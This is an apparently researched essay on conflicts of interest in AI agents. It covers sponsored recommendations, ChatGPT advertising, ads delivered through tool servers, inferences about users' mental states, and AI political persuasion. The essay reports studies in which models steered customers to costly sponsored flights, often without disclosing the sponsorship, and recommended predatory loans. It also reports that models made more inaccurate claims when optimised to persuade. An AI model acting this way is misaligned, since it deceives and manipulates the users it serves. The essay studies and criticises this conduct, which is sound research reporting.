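In both studies, the researchers ordered the AI to promote something. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with weaker instructions. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its instructions encouraged it to favour certain airlines, which paid the booking company a commission, but left the final decision to the model. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

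Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this formula to each model's recommendations:

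P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter α is the model's baseline leaning towards the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and γ is how much it responds to the company's commission. An extra $400 is 10% of the wealth of someone with $4,000 but only 0.2% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β would favour the sponsored flight less often for the poorer customer.

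Most models leaned substantially towards the sponsor at baseline, and most responded somewhat to the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, perhaps partly because some already favoured the sponsor so often that a bigger commission could hardly increase the bias. Still, the pattern suggests that most of the bias came from the instruction to favour certain airlines rather than the size of the commission.

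This fits Li's simulation of selective questioning, in which telling a newer model that the platform would profit from a product changed nothing. A model that is only told about a financial interest may well ignore it. But the company that runs an agent also writes its instructions, which users don't normally see.

When a customer asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline, every model brought up a sponsored flight instead in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but when models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5 left it out 98% of the time, although it was among the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight.

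Some recommendations could have done serious harm. When a sponsor offered predatory loans and a customer asked a relevant question, GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time. In a milder test, a student asked for help with a maths problem. All the models tried to solve it, but many then promoted a sponsored study service that the student no longer needed.

Telling models to act only in the customer's interest made most of them recommend the sponsored flight less often, though many still did so part of the time. The instruction usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend it more, often in over 90% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, when not using extended reasoning, favoured the customer more after any instruction about whose interests to serve, even one to serve only the company. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently. But because the effect varied between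 models, a company has to test the instruction on the model it uses to know whether it works.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads are labelled and appear beneath the answer, only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can avoid them by accepting a lower limit on messages.

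When ads launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI said that it matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. If several advertisers were eligible, it said, the most relevant ad would appear first. By October, its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* said that the ranking also depended on how much advertisers bid. A custom language model now infers what users want over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

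Past chats and saved memories can influence the ads ChatGPT shows unless the user switches this off. Someone who asked about moving house last month might therefore see an ad for a removal firm below a recipe this month. Even with personalisation off, the current conversation can still influence the ads. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, never the chats. OpenAI can therefore honour its promise to keep conversations private from advertisers while its own advertising system reads them.

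OpenAI also promises that ads do not affect answers. It says the ads run on systems separate from the chat model, which has no access to an ad unless the user shares it and asks about it. The company doesn't allow ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it accepts no political advertising. It doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet stricter conditions.

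In April, OpenAI began showing ads to people who weren't logged in, and its new US privacy policy said it might receive information from advertisers about what users bought from them, according to the trade site PPC Land (2026). By the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026), and OpenAI was opening ad sales in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. In October it introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

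OpenAI's September announcement, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, matters more for the conflict of interest because it introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. The business pays for the agent and the user chooses to talk to it, so this is closer to walking into a shop than to getting slanted advice from a friend. That may make people more guarded than the readers in the Princeton study, whose chatbot was supposed to help them find a book. But even in the group of readers who got a warning and labels, most chose a sponsored book. Experiments with Sponsored Agents could show whether knowing who pays for the whole conversation protects people better.

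### Will the wall between ads and answers hold?

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the test began. In a *New York Times* essay, she compared the company's direction with Facebook's early decisions about advertising. According to PPC Land's summary, she argued that commercial pressure would push OpenAI step by step towards deeper integration with the advertising industry. She was less concerned about the labelled boxes in the February test than about what would follow them. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* similarly predicts that ads in ChatGPT will become harder to recognise as ads.

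OpenAI's advertising targets explain why critics expect such pressure. The company has reportedly told investors that it expects $100 billion in advertising revenue within four years, according to AdExchanger. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. With that many users, the revenue rate in August came to less than a dollar per user a year, while $100 billion would be more than $80 per user. More users, more ads or higher prices could close some of that gap without changing ChatGPT's answers. In a July interview, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an advertising executive at the company said that it wanted ads to be "very native", both in how people experience them and in how it ranks them. In advertising, "native" usually means that ads blend in with the surrounding content.

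Other critics doubt that outsiders could tell if advertising began to influence a model's answers. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders ask whether a model might slant an answer about politics towards a party that had paid its maker. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't inspect the training process, so they can't check whether it has tilted answers towards a product. It also questions whether ChatGPT can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

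OpenAI replies that ads pay for free access and that anyone who dislikes them can avoid them. It says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued in June that people should judge the ads by whether they help users get things done. In March the company reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads.

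The argument about access has some force, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and many could not pay for it. But an audit with 91 simulated accounts found that users with lower incomes were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The trust figures are less persuasive. They may show that people don't mind the ads, but people in the Princeton study were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, even when the chatbots were steering them.

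Hitzig's prediction has held up fairly well. Within nine months OpenAI added bidding, purchase data, people without accounts and agents that speak for businesses. None of these changes broke its promise about answers, and Pouryousef and colleagues' audit of simulated accounts found the ads below the response and separate from it. But an ad's position doesn't show whether the money affects the text above it. Researchers could test that by asking ChatGPT the same questions about a company's products before and after the company starts to advertise, and comparing any changes in the answers with those for similar companies that don't advertise.

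### Rivals, and ads that arrive through an agent's tools

OpenAI's rivals have made different choices. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), although Google's AI search summaries have carried ads since 2024. Anthropic was deliberately staying out of consumer advertising in May, according to the training site AESOP Academy (2026). Microsoft's Copilot was already using people's chat history to personalise ads in 2024. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, which it can do without showing ads, so a rule that covered only ads would not apply.

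An agent can show users advertising even if its provider sells none. Agents get much of their information from outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call other companies' services. If a tool's response contains a paid item, the agent reads it with the rest of the response, and the model's output determines whether the user sees the item and its label.

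In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 open MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). Of the 6,499 ads they found, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave no indication that they were ads, who was behind them or why they appeared. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination, and a widely used blocklist for web advertising matched fewer than one link in twenty.

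Most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if someone buys. Such a link needn't change the recommendation, because the operator may add it to a result that would have appeared anyway. Items that advertisers had paid to insert can change what the agent receives and in what order, but these were much rarer. The researchers found 197 of them, on nine servers. They couldn't examine another 159,724 servers that require a login, and they didn't measure how often people's agents use the servers with ads.

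When a query added an intention to buy, or its purpose changed in some other way, the tools replaced a large share of the ads even if the subject stayed the same, but each tool's disclosure didn't change. So if the tenant's agent uses a listings service that earns referral fees, the links the agent receives may depend on how ready to rent she sounds. An ad-free plan wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the listings service collects the referral fees and the company that runs her agent may not know about them.

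## What can an agent infer about its user's mind?

The tenant's agent could pick up many things she doesn't tell it, including how ready she sounds. It could guess at her health if she asks it to move a viewing because of a hospital appointment, at her confidence if she has it rewrite a message to her landlord three times, and at how her last job ended if she turns down every flat near her old office.

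### What an agent sees

An agent has long conversations in which people explain why they want something, while a search engine mostly gets short queries and clicks. The agent may also remember these conversations for months. If a user connects her accounts, it can read her messages and calendar. If she writes with its help, it also has her drafts, including any angry message she decided not to send. Its software could record how long she hesitates before approving something. It can also learn from how she reacts to its suggestions. If she is looking for a flat, for example, it could test a guess that she is short of money by showing her a cheaper one and checking how quickly she replies.

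People reveal a lot even in ordinary chats. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories, containing 1.24 million messages, from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classed 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Of these, 1.5% stated the person's age and 0.3% their gender, while a quarter were about work or education and 12% were about mood, personality or state of mind.

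Searches reveal some traits better than chats do, though. In the same study, 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories. A model inferred age, education and voting preference best from the chats, but gender, religion and income best from the searches. An agent that searches the web for its user could have both kinds of record.

### From messages to a profile

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory, which holds facts taken from what a user wrote, from inference, which goes beyond those facts. They built a tool that shows people how a model gets from one to the other. In one example, a user asks for help with a note requesting sick leave. The model first extracts facts, such as that she woke up with a fever again and that she offered to send some work to a client that night. It then looks up related facts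 from earlier conversations and adds general knowledge about illness and workplaces. It guesses that she may feel under pressure to work while ill, and that she may have a continuing health problem. It gives each guess a confidence score, 78% for the one about pressure, and merges or revises guesses that overlap. The score is only the model's own estimate, and she may have offered to work because she likes her job.

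Commercial systems already do the first part of this without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. The system had created 96% of them without a request from the user. Just over half contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were grounded in what the user had said. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) similarly found that users had asked for fewer than 5% of the 7,051 memories in the four-country histories. They counted a request only if the user's message contained a phrase like "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests. The memory system they studied was also older than OpenAI's current one, which processes many past conversations in the background.

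Storing a remark can change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque describe a user who asked about a passing symptom and was then recorded as having a "persistent dry cough". They argue that such notes make health information riskier, but their figures support this only weakly, since their classifier rated the same share of memories and conversations, 3.6%, as high-risk. The clearer danger is that memory collects in one place the details a user mentioned over months.

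Models also form impressions of their users that don't appear in any list of memories. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for reading these impressions from a model's internal activity and altering them. When the researchers altered a model's impression of the user's intentions, they changed whether it refused the same request. Deleting every stored memory would therefore not stop an agent from forming a new impression of its user in the next conversation.

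### How the profile changes what the agent does

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a personalised agent can select or compute whatever seems relevant to the current request, without using everything it holds. If the tenant once mentioned sleeping badly, her agent might leave out flats above bars when it searches and avoid early mornings when it books viewings. She would see the shortlist and the appointment times, but not the note about her sleep that explains both.

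Agents can act on indirect cues about who their users are. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models matched conversations with and without indirect cues to the user's demographic group. The cues often changed the models' recommendations, even though no user had stated an identity. The researchers found an internal signal that tracked these changes closely in some cases, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal was often more effective at reducing the changes than telling the model to ignore demographics, so an agent may still make assumptions about its user after she tells it not to.

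A profile can also influence the choices that are used as evidence for it. If the agent infers that the tenant cares most about quiet and shows her only quiet flats, any flat she chooses will be quiet, and her choice will appear to confirm the inference. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examines a different loop, in which users of agents with lasting memory disclose more because of what they have already disclosed.

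### How accurate are the guesses?

Models are fairly good at guessing some facts about people. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which 1,057 users had stated personal characteristics such as their age, gender or religion, then asked an openly available model to guess those characteristics from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often the guesses were right with how many people in each group the model found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

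The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people with fluent English as Americans. It classified only half of the women as women, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group.

Personality seems much harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' ratings with a ten-question personality test each person took in the same session. No correlation exceeded 0.27, so the ratings accounted for at most about 7% of the differences in people's test scores. When the researchers had one model rate the transcripts repeatedly, it gave nearly the same ratings each time, so consistent ratings are not evidence of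 accuracy. That model also did no better with a full transcript than with about 1,000 words.

These were small or older models, and such a short test measures personality only roughly, so the best achievable accuracy is probably higher. The result still matters for the manipulation experiment by Sabour and colleagues, because their agents were given participants' personality scores, which a real agent would have to infer.

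*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could infer emotional state and other personal facts from 240 artificial conversations. One model played a person with a profile taken from a US health survey, and another played a supportive chatbot. A model then read each conversation and guessed up to 21 facts about the person. When it made a guess, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time. It identified the level of distress (low, moderate or serious) in 65% of cases, but identified how often the person got social or emotional support in only 40%.

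Real people may be harder to read than these artificial users. The artificial users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, while clients did so in 27% of the real counselling sessions that the researchers used for comparison.

An agent connected to a watch or headset would also have access to bodily signals. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) cites research that used heart rate to measure emotional arousal and eye movements to find what had caught someone's attention. A fast pulse doesn't show whether the user is frightened or delighted, but an agent that can also read the message she has just received might make a good guess.

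### What private messages did and didn't reveal about 80 teenagers

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), by Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, is the most careful test of what a model can learn from private messages. The researchers recruited 80 adolescents through a study of depression and suicide risk. The participants donated 2,409,023 private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires about the past month. The researchers then tested whether ten openly available models could predict the answers, giving them only messages from the month each questionnaire covered rather than a participant's whole archive.

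The researchers tried several ways of finding relevant messages. In the most successful, a model rewrote each question as things people might actually write, such as that they couldn't sleep because they kept doing something, and searched for similar messages. The table shows how this method performed when the models predicted overall questionnaire scores.

| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness to the real score | Correlation with the real scores |
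|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination on social media | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 91.6% | 0.27 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 73.9% | 0.05 |
| Feeling of belonging | 76.1% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −0.14 |
| Support from friends and followers | 69.4% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −0.23 |

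Closeness is 100% minus the prediction's error as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, a prediction that is one point off is 75% close. Correlation measures whether the models gave higher scores to the people who really had them. The two measures differed most clearly for comparing oneself with others, where the predictions were 83.3% close but the correlation was slightly negative. The models had given nearly everyone a score near the middle, with less than half the real spread, which kept most errors small without showing who really scored higher.

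The models were best at inferring things that happen in messages, such as insults, exclusion and talk of suicide, and much worse at inferring how participants felt about their lives. To find out why, Ding and colleagues analysed 204 of the models' reasoning traces. One model predicted a support score of 3.8 based on messages in which friends listened and offered help, but the participant had reported 0. Another discounted such exchanges and predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. A third treated affectionate messages as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum score of 7 for a participant who had reported 2.

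Models also confused participants' experiences with other people's. One counted friends' disclosures along with the participant's own, and predicted a lot of talk about mental health for someone who had reported none. Finding more relevant messages didn't always help, and for social support it made the predicted scores less accurate.

With only 80 participants, the small negative correlations could be due to chance. The researchers also had to use models that they could run on their own secure system, which ruled out the strongest commercial ones. Ding and colleagues argue that even a better model cannot supply a feeling that the messages don't contain. They are right that the messages can't prove such a feeling, but a model may still be able to predict it, because feelings can leave statistical traces even when people never put them into words. A stronger model with a year of someone's email,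 calendar and drafts might find some of these traces. It could also ask the person whether they feel supported, as Ding and colleagues recommend when the evidence is insufficient.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, an agent company screens 1,000 users for a mental-health condition that 50 of them have. Its test catches 80% of those who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, so it flags 40 people who have the condition and 95 who don't.

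| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doesn't have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 people flagged, 40 have the condition, so about 30% of the flags are right. But a flagged user is six times as likely to have the condition as the average user. A flag would therefore justify asking her a tactful question, but not treating her as ill.

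The same test's flags would be right far more often in a group where the condition was common. If a third of the users had it, about 80% of the flags would be right. Wang and colleagues designed a third of their artificial users to have serious distress, so a company could not assume that a system that worked on them would work as well on its customers.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the agent does next. If it mentions a helpline, most of the 95 people wrongly flagged won't be bothered. But it might refuse them ordinary requests, tell a parent, or start softening bad news, and they would have no idea why. The 10 people it missed might also suffer if they relied on it to notice.

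Correct guesses can do harm too. If an agent rightly concludes that the tenant is desperate, anyone who gets hold of that conclusion can hold out for a higher rent. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, one participant felt violated by an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity, given the political climate. Another didn't want anyone to learn what was new in their unpublished research. (Whether knowing a person's traits makes political messages more persuasive is a separate question, and one that experiments have tested directly.)

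### What users expect, accept and try to prevent

Most people are bad at telling what a model could work out about them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts that each let a model infer one of eight characteristics, such as age, income or occupation. The participants identified the right characteristic 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

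The researchers then told participants what the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent that inference. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Participants most often reworded the text but left the clue in place. One succeeded by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another kept "MBA" and cut a different word. The texts were invented and about strangers, so people might try harder to protect their own secrets. But they would also have less help, because no chatbot tells its users which inference to guard against.

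When people see what a model infers about them, many are more intrigued than upset. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average and considered 77% of the inferences accurate. That percentage seems high given the poor results on personality, but many of the inferences concerned interests and goals, which chats reveal more directly, and people readily accept general descriptions of themselves. The participants had also volunteered to share their histories, so they were probably more comfortable with such inferences than most people.

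Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Fifteen were troubled by how the system could have known such things. Some also objected to accurate inferences because they saw no reason for the system to make them. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or feelings.

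Participants' comfort with an inference depended strongly on who would use it. They rated their comfort at 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside services took actions based on it.

An agent's autonomy affects people's privacy concerns in a less obvious way. For *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people supply real personal information, including things they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An agent then spoke for each of them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Some participants had to approve every message, some could only watch, and the agent asked the rest for permission only when it detected something sensitive.

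Giving the agent access to everything raised people's privacy concerns. But those who approved every message were no less worried, on average, than those who could only watch. People were less worried, and trusted the agent more, when it asked for approval only on sensitive messages. They also felt more in control, and they spotted leaks better than people who checked every message. This fits the evidence that people approve almost anything after enough requests.

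The chat lasted only a few minutes, and no secret reached an actual boss or mother because the other speakers weren't real. People can also worry less without being at less risk. The arrangement protects them only if the agent can recognise what they consider sensitive, which requires it to make a judgement about their minds.

### Is it an intrusion, or what people always do?

A friend can tell from a text message that someone is unhappy, and nobody thinks the friend has violated a right. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* that people are quite reliable at reading one another's minds from words and behaviour. If the friend's inference is acceptable, it isn't obvious why it would be wrong for an agent to draw the same conclusion from the same message. An agent would also be worse at helping its user if it couldn't tell when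 they were upset.

Magee and colleagues argue that protecting only data from the brain makes little sense when facial expressions, heart rate and social media activity can also reveal mental states. They would extend protection to what they call cognitive biometric data, meaning bodily and behavioural data that can be used to infer thoughts, feelings or intentions. It is hard to decide where this protection should end, because almost everything a person does is evidence of what she thinks. A rule that covered all such evidence would include even ordinary records such as shopping lists.

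An agent company, unlike a friend, can make inferences about millions of people at once. This scale creates two problems. At the error rate in the invented example, a company with a million users would wrongly flag 95,000 of them. A company can also search all its users for people who are lonely or in debt. Both are good reasons to restrict what companies do with inferences. But if inferring something about one person doesn't invade that person's mind, making the same kind of inference about a million people doesn't invade anyone's mind either.

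Another possible difference is that a stored note may outlast the state of mind it describes, while friends forget, and revise their opinions when they see that the cough has gone. But a user can delete a note, and she can't make a friend forget, so this difference matters mainly when people don't know that the note exists. Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that ChatGPT didn't always notify them when it saved a note. The difference doesn't apply to guesses that a model makes on the spot and never stores.

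The argument from use is stronger. A secretary who notices that her employer is exhausted does her job if she moves a meeting but betrays him if she sells the information to the other side, even though she drew the same conclusion in both cases. Zaman and Hoque appeal to a theory of this kind, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy is violated when information leaves the setting in which a person shared it, against the norms of that setting. The theory explains why Monteiro's participants minded advertisers more than the AI company, but it doesn't fully explain why some of them objected to accurate inferences that nobody had yet used.

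A better explanation starts from the idea that mental privacy is control over what others learn about one's mind. Rainey and colleagues note that people mostly read one another from signs given on purpose. People have a lifetime of practice at hiding their feelings from others, and they know roughly what a friend will notice. They lack that practice with a model, as shown by the participants who could barely tell which characteristics a text gave away. On this view, the tenant loses some mental privacy when her agent draws conclusions she couldn't have foreseen, even if it never uses them against her. She loses less than she would to a brain scanner, because she can still decide what to type.

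Rainey and colleagues compare a person whose brain is being recorded to a diarist who writes less candidly after learning that someone else can read the diary. They fear that brain recording would make people afraid to think freely. An agent can't read thoughts that its user keeps to herself, but many people think by writing, and a user who suspects that each draft is used to profile her may stop trying out ideas she isn't sure of.

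Rainey and colleagues also worry that people will treat a machine's reading of a mind as more objective than the person's own account. The results from the 80 teenagers suggest that this would often be a mistake. When an agent wrongly decides that the tenant is depressed, her complaint is that it treats her as depressed when she isn't. It is odd to call this error a breach of mental privacy, because the agent hasn't learned anything about her mind. But to correct it, she may have to tell the agent more about her feelings than she intended.

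## How strongly can conversation with an AI change political views?

In experiments so far, AI has changed political views mainly by making a lot of relevant claims very quickly. Personal information about the user, which an agent might collect in a profile, has added little. Nearly all of these experiments paid people to discuss a political subject with an AI instructed to persuade them. When researchers instead had a chatbot slip political arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, their opinions hardly changed.

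### AI against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

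The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions more than they or any other group did.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
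|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

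In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. However, it is easy to give away a pound that a researcher has just handed over, so the result may not apply to a monthly direct debit.

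Most of these effects wore off. In follow-up surveys five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The humans were also strangers working by text, and they couldn't paste in material they had prepared. A neighbour talking to someone in person might be much more persuasive than they were.

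Chatbots can also change political views more than campaign advertising does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Talking to a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while watching a 30- to 60-second video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted 13.6% of people and an advertisement shifted about 5.9%. The advertising figure comes from an earlier experiment, and Chen and colleagues adjusted it for differences between the samples.

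These percentages are shares of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale. The conversations also took more attention than the advertisement. A typical one had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the advertisement may have been just as effective per minute. Campaigns can also show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, which is much harder to do with a conversation.

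### Is it the amount of information?

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from speed and length. Debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached group. Its fact-checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

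Slowing the AI down also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, though their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far. The experiment therefore shows that an AI limited to human speed and length loses its persuasive advantage, but only suggests that this happens because it makes fewer claims.

A larger study by some of the same researchers had similar results. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal experiences,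 shifted opinions by less than 8.3 points.

Training also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, and it made one small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add slightly less than 3.5 points. A company could therefore make its agent considerably more persuasive through an update that users would have no particular reason to notice.

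The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An automated check rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

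A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information, so falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of asking the model for so many facts. It is still a problem, because people are bad at spotting it. In the experiments with debaters, whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

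This makes it harder to say whether such conversations count as persuasion or manipulation. An AI that offers evidence gives people reasons, and more evidence may leave them better informed. But persuasion requires reasons that people can assess, and no one can assess 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. A resident who wanted to know whether the forest plan was sound could check the claims afterwards, perhaps with a different agent. If she never does, the number of claims may persuade her more than their content.

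Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence against the information theory. They reused the instruction to use facts and evidence, and found that it did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall. It increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations. Changes of opinion had no clear link with citing sources and figures, but a strong link with urging people to do something specific, such as ringing a state representative. These are only correlations, and chatbots may urge action on people who are already changing their minds.

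Both sets of results can be right. The amount of information an AI provides may explain why it is more persuasive than a person who types slowly, even if telling the AI to be informative doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

### Does knowing the person add much?

Personalising an AI's messages makes them very little more persuasive, at least with the kinds of personal information that researchers have tested. In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on this kind of information plus facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

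*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4 sent some people a single generic message and others a message tailored to their traits and beliefs. It argued with a third group over six turns and interviewed a fourth to draw out their own reasons for changing their minds. The approaches generally shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, though the interviews had no clear effect on views about immigration. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, but the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, so they would have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points.

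A likely explanation is that different people respond to political arguments in much the same way. Choosing a different argument for each person helps only if different arguments convince different people. If a good argument for building homes works on most people, learning about each person does little to make an AI more persuasive.

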